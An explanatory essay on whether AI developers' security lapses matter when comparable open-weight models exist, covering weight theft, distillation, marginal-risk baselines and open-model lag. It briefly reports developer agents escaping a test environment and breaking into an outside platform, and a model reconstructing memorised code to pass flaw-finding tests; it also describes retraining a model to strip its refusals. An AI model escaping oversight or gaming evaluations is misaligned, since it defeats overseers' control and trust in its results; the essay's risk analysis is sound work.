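# Whether an AI developer's security lapses matter when comparable models are widely available

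## The question and the argument behind it

A company that trains an advanced AI model usually keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to it. Suppose thieves copy the model when another company already offers one of similar ability as a free download. The theft hurts the first company, which spent a great deal of money making its model. It is less clear that the theft hurts anyone else much, because a criminal gang or an army that wanted such a model could have downloaded the free one. Some people conclude from cases like this that a developer's security lapses matter little to the rest of the world so long as comparable models are widely available.

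The case involves a widely available comparable model, which already exists, and a theft, which is unconfirmed. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gives away a model called Kimi K3. The company says the model trails the best models of the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some of them at certain tasks, such as rebuilding a software project from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risk, reports that no publicly documented theft of a model's weights was known up to December 2025.

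### What a developer has to protect

A large language model, the kind of AI model mostly at issue, is a neural network with billions of weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want to steal them. Building a leading model takes data, expertise and a vast amount of computing. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model takes far less. The thief needs the layout of the network, which the weights themselves may reveal, and some computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

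Most leading developers keep their models on their own computers. Customers send text through an interface and receive only the model's answer. A developer can instead publish the model's weights, making it an open-weight model. Users can then run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor their use or take the model back.

A thief who copies a model's weights can escape its safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use. Some safeguards are part of the model, which developers train to refuse certain requests. Others operate around it: filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account. RUSI (2026), a British defence institute, similarly distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which is anything larger that someone builds with it. The thief gets the model without the system, so the filters and account checks stay on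 the developer's servers. The thief can then remove the trained refusals with some further training.

### Five kinds of lapse

Developers can lose control in at least five ways, and these put different things into different hands.

Theft of weights is in theory the gravest lapse, because the thief keeps the model permanently and nobody monitors how he uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, and that thieves face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a company. Two years earlier, RAND counted at least one and arguably two leading models that had leaked irretrievably, one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. These cases do not contradict the later report if a leak by someone with permission to hold the model does not count as theft. The absence of publicly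 known thefts is weak evidence in any case, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Someone who gains unauthorised access to a restricted model can use it but does not get a copy. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and let only about 40 companies use it. A handful of people in a private chat group gained access the same day. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from details exposed in an earlier leak. They had reportedly not used it for attacks. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had found no evidence of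 any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random chat group could get in, China already had, but the only evidence he offered was how easy the break-in had been.

In a safeguard failure, the developer still controls the model, but the model helps an ordinary customer with something it should have refused. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen the safeguards. Part of the protection had failed, but Anthropic could still find the misuse because the model runs on its own machines.

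Large-scale distillation is slower and looks like ordinary business. Distilling a model means training another model on its outputs, so that the second picks up some of the first one's abilities. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

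Anthropic has an interest in making this accusation, since it competes with the companies it names and campaigns for export controls against China. But the American government has since made the same charge. In an April 2026 memo, the White House warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six companies in a joint advisory and called distillation the core of their development strategy, CyberScoop reported. These accusations do not establish how much of the rivals' ability is copied, which Anthropic describes as "in significant part".

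In the last kind of lapse, no outsider is involved, and a developer's own agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can escape its test environment. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

### How well developers guard their weights

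RAND's 2024 report supplied the scale that most people in the field now use. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that run from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, extortion and armed break-ins. It sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and gives experts' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how likely a single operation by each class is to succeed with each method. The danger from repeated operations is greater. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed about 64% of the time. Eight of the methods were rated out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for the two strongest, so a company can be well defended against criminals and still be unable to stop a state.

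From the classes of attacker RAND derived five security levels. Each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that enter at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
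| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight layers |

RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest security levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. At the highest level, some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

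Estimates of the leading developers' security differ by about one level. In *Security*, a conference talk from May 2025, Thiergart put most of them at the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced were perhaps doing some SL4 work and that a few had much lower standards. She co-leads a cross-industry group working towards SL5, so she is well placed to know, but she called this her own estimate and noted that developers do not publish the information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) stated that no company met SL3. By 2026, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3 and credited Anthropic with a few SL4-type measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run.

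That could reflect progress over a year or more lenient grading. The Mythos incident gives some reason to suspect lenient grading, because SL3 requires suppliers to be as secure as the developer itself, and the group got in through a contractor's access. However, RAND's levels measure how well model weights are protected, and no one has reported that the group took any.

Developers' own promises support about the same conclusion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the security standard that Anthropic then applied to its stronger models. The standard was meant to stop attackers including criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that target many organisations. It did not cover a state that singled out Anthropic and devised a new attack against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some other developers have made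 no public security commitments.

The group that Thiergart co-leads wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion to spend. The defences include buildings made to the specifications of intelligence facilities and networks with no outside connection, and work on some of them has to start years in advance. Developers are therefore being asked to spend heavily and work more slowly to protect models whose near-equivalents may be free online, and it is reasonable to ask whether that is worth it.

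### The argument in four premises

The case for discounting lapses is strongest where the stolen model and the free one are the same. RAND, whose report is otherwise a long argument for guarding weights, accepts this and leaves published models out: once anyone can download a model, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". The argument stretches that point from identical models to similar ones:

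1. A lapse matters only by the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway.
2. The actors who would exploit the lapse can obtain a substitute, meaning another model that does the same harmful job at similar cost and with similar success.
3. Where they cannot obtain one yet, the interval before they can is too short to matter.
4. A lapse does harm only by giving others a capability.

Therefore, when comparable models are widely available, a developer's lapse matters little.

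The argument is sound only if all four premises are true, and whether they are true can depend on the kind of lapse or the kind of attacker.

Counting only added harm, which analysts call marginal risk, is a natural way to compare policies, and it is odd to blame a theft for damage that would have occurred without it. But the premise that only added harm matters is false if a developer is also responsible for harm that someone else would otherwise have caused. A dealer who sells a gun to a man he knows is planning a murder is not excused because the man could have bought one at the shop next door. The premise also gives no definite answer until someone specifies what would have happened without the theft.

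The general evidence on substitutes favours the argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. But that gap describes overall ability, and an attacker needs a model for a particular task. If the open-weight model is worse at that task, or requires hardware or expertise he lacks, it is no substitute for him, even if the two models are close on average. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. If Anthropic and the American agencies are even partly right about distillation, some of the substitutes would also owe their quality to earlier security lapses, and it would be strange to use those lapses to excuse another.

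The length of the interval is disputed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives 6 to 12 months, based on older studies than the one behind the Singapore figure. Whether either interval is long enough to matter depends on what attackers and defenders do with the time. Anthropic bet that a head start is worth having when it restricted the release of Mythos. The 40 companies were to repair their software before anyone else had such a tool, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities. If a head start of a few months prevents serious harm, the interval matters and the premise is false.

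The idea that security lapses do harm only by giving others a capability fits theft and distillation reasonably well. It fits the escape of a developer's own agents poorly, because the agents do the damage themselves and nobody else need gain anything. Thiergart raised another exception in her talk when asked why American developers should guard their weights if China catches up and gives its own models away. She answered that an intruder who can reach the weights can also sabotage them, or corrupt the training data for the next model. She thought two closely matched rivals would have more reason to do this to each other than a leader and a straggler would. If she is right, this danger grows as comparable models become available.

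## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The argument for discounting lapses counts only marginal risk, which analysts find by subtraction:

*marginal risk = risk with the model or lapse − risk without it*

Marginal risk is the risk that a model or security lapse adds, and it can be large. Absolute risk is the total risk with the model or lapse present. Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, the situation assumed to exist without the model or lapse, and choosing a different baseline can greatly change the result.

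The marginal risk from a stolen model depends on the baseline. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a certain biological attack would kill 10,000 people. The chance of the attack in any year is 1% in a world with search engines but no language models, 1.5% once today's open-weight models exist, and 1.6% after a gang steals a better model and strips out its refusals. Multiplying each chance by 10,000 gives 100, 150 and 160 expected deaths a year. The last figure is the absolute risk after the theft, and it is 10 higher than in the world with open-weight models and 60 higher than in the world with only search engines.

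The theft caused only 10 of the expected deaths a year, because the open-weight models would have added their 50 anyway. But a government cannot use that figure to judge whether the total of 160 is tolerable. Ten expected deaths a year also still matter, even if calling them a 7% rise makes them sound minor. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

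In practice, analysts seldom have such numbers. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparing two models is easier than estimating the whole risk of either, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. It lists possible baselines, including human performance, the models of an earlier year, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes developers for using these baselines inconsistently.

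According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, it is also unclear whether a company's baseline should include its own existing systems or only those of its competitors. If a developer may count its own models, one that has already had a model stolen could cite that theft to make the next theft look harmless.

### Six steps for finding what a model adds

Published work on misuse often skips the subtraction. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a procedure for doing it properly. They were writing about open foundation models, which are large general-purpose models with published weights. They asked how much these models add to deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. An analysis should go through six steps:

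1. Name the threat, including who the attacker is, what resources he has and how he would carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Considering defences helps in judging lapses, because a more capable model does not always do more harm. An email filter can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, so a stolen model that writes excellent phishing emails may add little harm, even if nobody else offers one like it. Conversely, computer-generated images of child abuse may overwhelm the police, in which case more images do more harm even though many already exist.

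Kapoor and colleagues then took one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and scored it on every step. They found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven studies. The scores on the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, were as follows.

| Misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised phishing emails | None | No analysis of whether open models get past the defences in email services and operating systems |
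| Malware | None | No evidence that open models had contributed to incidents, and no comparison with web search or closed models |
| Disinformation | None | Evidence that content becomes cheaper, but not that it works or that spreading it becomes cheaper |
| Biological weapons | None | No comparison with information already on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Little direct comparison with closed models or other tools |
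| Sexual images made without consent | Partial | Growth linked to open models, but no comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Most computer-generated material linked to openly available image models, which are hard to watermark or monitor |

When a study leaves out a comparison, the marginal risk is unknown. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but that it does not by itself show an increase in risk. This table is therefore not evidence that open models add little risk, though someone who wants to discount lapses might read it that way.

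They also worked through two cases themselves, with opposite results. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated tools that find security flaws in software. Attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use the new models as well, and they knew of no malicious users who had succeeded with an open model. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, even though the baseline was far from zero. A single Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 such images with older techniques. Open models added to the risk because a user could adapt one to a specific person, others with no expertise could then use the result, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop.

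Kapoor and colleagues gave flaw-finding its low rating in February 2024, on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview so good at finding flaws that it kept the model from general release. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences did, so their rating is not a finding about current models.

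The framework has other limits, most of which the paper lists. It does not weigh benefits against risks, so it cannot settle by itself whether to release a model. It covers only known dangers. It deals with intentional misuse and sets aside scenarios in which AI systems take control, so it does not cover a lapse like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

### Baselines in two American policy reports

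The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, adopted the idea of marginal risk in its 2024 report on open-weight models, which President Biden had ordered. Most of the companies and campaign groups that commented had recommended this. NTIA's test is stricter than that of Kapoor and colleagues, who let the analyst choose a reference point. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones. It must also be greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines. Finally, it must come from future open-weight models and go beyond the risk from those already released.

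Requiring all three comparisons makes the marginal risk smaller. In the invented example, today's open-weight models add 50 expected deaths to those that search engines make possible. Another equally capable open-weight model would add none by NTIA's test, because the released models already account for those 50. If closed models gave attackers the same help, even the original 50 would not count as marginal risk.

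That is reasonable given what NTIA was asked. It had to advise on whether to restrict open weights specifically, and a rule aimed at them makes little sense if closed models and search engines are just as dangerous. Theft calls for a different comparison because the thief turns a closed model into one he can run without safeguards. What matters to him is how the guarded version compares with the unguarded models he could already get. NTIA also refused to draw the conclusion that the argument for discounting lapses needs. It said that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that developers and governments should manage the risks of both.

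NTIA admitted that its test is hard to apply in practice because researchers mostly study models that are already public. Evidence that would justify holding a model back might therefore appear only after its release, when it is too late to recall the copies.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) bears on this difficulty. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report, and Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, had also co-led the work on the six steps. Its leading principle is that policy should balance the benefits of AI against its "material risks". It also advises policymakers not to wait for observed harm, and to use modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing as evidence. With such evidence, they can estimate before a model is released how much risk it would add. OpenAI attempted such an estimate two months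 after the report came out.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety testing, which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Testing the model as OpenAI meant to release it would have revealed little, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model. The team therefore retrained the larger version of gpt-oss to make it as dangerous as they could, a process they called malicious fine-tuning.

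The researchers imagined an attacker with real expertise, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not have built such a model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. Its score on a general science test stayed about the same. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while it worked and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

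The team compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. Attackers could already download the open-weight models, so these were the baseline for marginal risk. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Performing below o3 was therefore a rough sign that gpt-oss was acceptable in absolute terms.

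| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on making biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better, by a statistically significant margin |
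| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web search |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The retraining was necessary because the model OpenAI meant to release refused to answer and so scored about zero on the long-answer test. After retraining, it scored higher than the experts, who got roughly 20%. It remained worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even with extra training for that purpose.

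Retraining did little to improve the model's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts to solve three-quarters of the professional puzzles. An attacker searching through published code might tolerate that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

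"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already available. OpenAI released the model partly because of these results.

Some flaws in the comparison make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model and tested the open-weight rivals largely as released, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those. In a fairer comparison, with gpt-oss as released and without web search, another open-weight model scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. Other flaws make gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training data was fairly small, the tools were basic, and a determined attacker might restore some of the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. The scores also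 don't reflect how easy each model is to run and adapt, which could matter a good deal to a real attacker. "Small marginal risk" is a fair reading of the results, but the uncertainty is wide, and Wallace and colleagues called their estimates noisy.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object less to the measurements than to how OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss. They grant that comparing it with existing models seems sensible, but they call those models "a moving target" and note that OpenAI judged its own release by its own rules. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio ran some of the tests with the company, and other outsiders gave advice, but OpenAI did not need their approval to release the model.

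The baseline changed while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had completed its analysis, so it left them out. Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Anyone repeating OpenAI's test after that would have had a baseline that included gpt-oss and the newer models.

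### How the baseline creeps upwards

Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the existing risk by no more than 10%, and each developer measures from the world as he finds it. If *R* is the risk at the start, the most that the rule permits after *n* releases is

*R × 1.1ⁿ*

If each release adds the permitted 10% to the current risk, the total more than doubles by the eighth release and reaches about 2.6 times the original by the tenth, although every release passed. The permitted increase also grows, from 10% of the original risk for the first release to nearly 24% for the tenth, because it is 10% of a larger total each time. Limiting each release to a fixed amount, as the advice about heart attacks and sharks suggests, slows the growth but doesn't stop it, since ten additions of a tenth of the original risk still double it.

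The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, uses the term "risk creep" for a gradual rise in risk that goes unnoticed. Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to what a developer includes in the baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous one.

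The figure of 2.6 is an upper limit, and the real total could be much lower. It assumes that every release uses its full allowance and that the additions accumulate. A model that only matches existing ones may add almost nothing, and better defences can reduce the total risk between releases. Williams and colleagues present the frog scenario as plausible and do not claim to have observed it.

However, the baseline can creep upward even under a strict rule. Some of the scores in the gpt-oss study had margins of error several percentage points wide. A developer who releases a model whenever tests show no clear increase in capabilities could miss a small real one, and the next developer would then unknowingly start from the higher level. Wallace and colleagues recognized this danger in their own method, cautioning that a series of open-weight releases could push capabilities to High or beyond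 without any single release standing out.

Security lapses can gradually raise the baseline for marginal risk. If a stolen model ends up online, it becomes part of the baseline for judging the next theft, and the second developer can then correctly say that its own lapse added little risk.

Developers can reasonably reply that withholding one release does not lower the baseline. Nobody can recall weights that are already on thousands of computers, and attackers lose nothing if one company holds back a model that adds nothing to what those weights offer. Williams and colleagues quote safety policies in which OpenAI and Google make similar points about safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a developer who sticks to a fixed standard could fall behind while others carry on with weaker safeguards.

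The reply is right about models that already exist, but it is much less persuasive about the next one, because each release becomes part of the baseline for later models. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in OpenAI's biology tests, so releasing gpt-oss probably raised the baseline a little. The reply is weaker still when a company's baseline includes models that its competitors have not yet released. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

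Without comparing a model's risk with a baseline, nobody could tell whether guarding the model prevents any harm. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* therefore goes too far when it rejects the concept of marginal risk as "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems". Its complaint is fair against people who treat a small marginal risk as permission, which NTIA refused to do.

### Ways to stop the creep

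A fixed baseline would stop the total risk from creeping up, but only if every developer observed the limit. Developers would measure every model against, say, the technology of 2023, however many dangerous models had appeared since. If the limit were 10% above that baseline, the first release to add the full 10% would leave no room for others to add any. Once a careless developer had broken the limit, a careful one would have to hold back even models that would make no difference to the risk, which is the handicap the Frontier Model Forum describes.

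Other industries avoid this because a regulator's rules bind all the companies at once. Williams and colleagues cite a European transport principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing practice. This baseline also moves, but the principle allows no increase in risk, so the standard can only become stricter over time. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

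A cumulative budget would set a ceiling on the total increase in risk and count each release's increase against it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends something close to this, urging developers to prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. But if ten releases had to share a total increase of 10%, each could add slightly less than 1%, and tests like those on gpt-oss cannot detect a difference that small. Somebody would also have to track the total and decide whether the first company to apply could use the whole budget.

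*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness in which developers must demonstrate that a release is safe in its context and may not rely on the precedent of earlier releases. Özcan and colleagues also want tiers, with stricter conditions for more advanced models. Someone would still have to decide what counts as safe, and against which baseline.

The easiest remedy is for developers to name their baseline and report absolute risk beside marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering both, and their comparison with o3 shows that a developer can do this roughly without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, by checking whether a model stays below a stated level of capability as well as whether it beats the models already available. This works only if the stated level stays fixed. OpenAI defines its High threshold in biology by the "meaningful counterfactual uplift"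 a model gives to novices. If a company began to count other AI models among the things novices already have, the threshold would rise with the baseline.

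## When another model is a real substitute

Suppose everyone agreed to count only marginal risk and to measure it against the models that exist today. Someone who wanted to dismiss a theft would still have to show that the attacker could have done the same damage with another model. That model would have to meet four conditions:

1. It succeeds at the harmful task itself about as often as the stolen model.
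2. The same attacker can obtain it.
3. He can use it without safeguards that would stop him.
4. He can afford to run it on the scale the attack requires.

A model that fails one of these conditions is not a full substitute. A rival company's closed model may be as capable as the stolen one and cost little to use, but it can't replace unguarded weights if its filters reliably block the attack. Whether a model is a substitute also depends on the attacker and the goal. A free model can meet the needs of a gang of extortionists as well as a stolen one would, yet be inadequate for an intelligence service.

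Equal success is a looser condition than it looks, because attackers can try again. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

A model that succeeds 70% of the time has a 91% chance of at least one success in two attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time needs 22 attempts to reach a 90% chance. The weaker model is nearly as useful if attempts take little money or effort and nobody is watching, but not on a guarded network. Repetition doesn't help with a task the model cannot do.

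### How far open-weight models lag

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the dispute about substitutes is largely about how good those models are. Analysts usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures it by taking an open model's score, finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and counting the months between the two releases.

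Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the gap in overall ability at about four months, based on an index that combines results from many tests. This estimate, from May 2026, covers the period since January and corresponds to eight points on the index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gap at three months and about seven points. The scores of individual models are less certain than these averages suggest. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159, which is wider than the gap itself.

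*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers the hacking ability of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged over four levels from beginner to expert. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

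The institute also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when new. UK AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore understates how far DeepSeek's model lags on this task.

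That headline figure is still smaller than the gap of 6 to 10 months that UK AISI measured through most of 2025. But the tests have limits. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, and the simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underrated them slightly. It also cautioned that the results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

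The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is UK AISI's American counterpart. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model roughly matched a closed model from six months earlier in overall ability and one from four months earlier in hacking. Two months before that assessment, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall.

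Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American systems by around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and gives a longer lag for the same model.

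| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
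| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| NIST, September 2026, via The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The two figures for GLM-5.3 may differ partly because the method can turn a tiny difference in score into two or more extra months of lag. Closed models' hacking ability rose sharply in April. If GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in late August, matches the April models, it is between four and five months behind. If it falls just short of them, the analyst has to compare it with the February models instead, and the lag becomes nearly seven months.

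A freely available model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. In June 2026, yaroslavvb found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time already scored 60. That nine-point difference matters to an attacker choosing between a free model and a stolen one.

### Why a close overall score can mislead

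GLM-5.2 scored almost as well as Mythos Preview on some of CAISI's tests and far worse on others. It did worst on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the repair and a version of the engine that still has the flaw. It then has to build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that uses the flaw for an attack.

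| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME | School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| CTF-Archive | Hard hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 21.4% | 57.2% |

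Both models get nearly everything right on the tests in the first two rows, so those tests cannot show how much better one model is than the other. Hacking also takes many steps, and each usually depends on the one before. If an attack has 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the attack 82% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it only 36% of the time. This may be one reason UK AISI found a wider gap on its simulated networks than on its short tasks, though the institute could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

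Scores can also overstate the ability of a model that has already seen the answers. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen the same behavior in closed models, so this result alone does not show that GLM-5.3 is worse than it seems. But an attacker searching software that these models have not memorized would get less help from any of them than such tests suggest.

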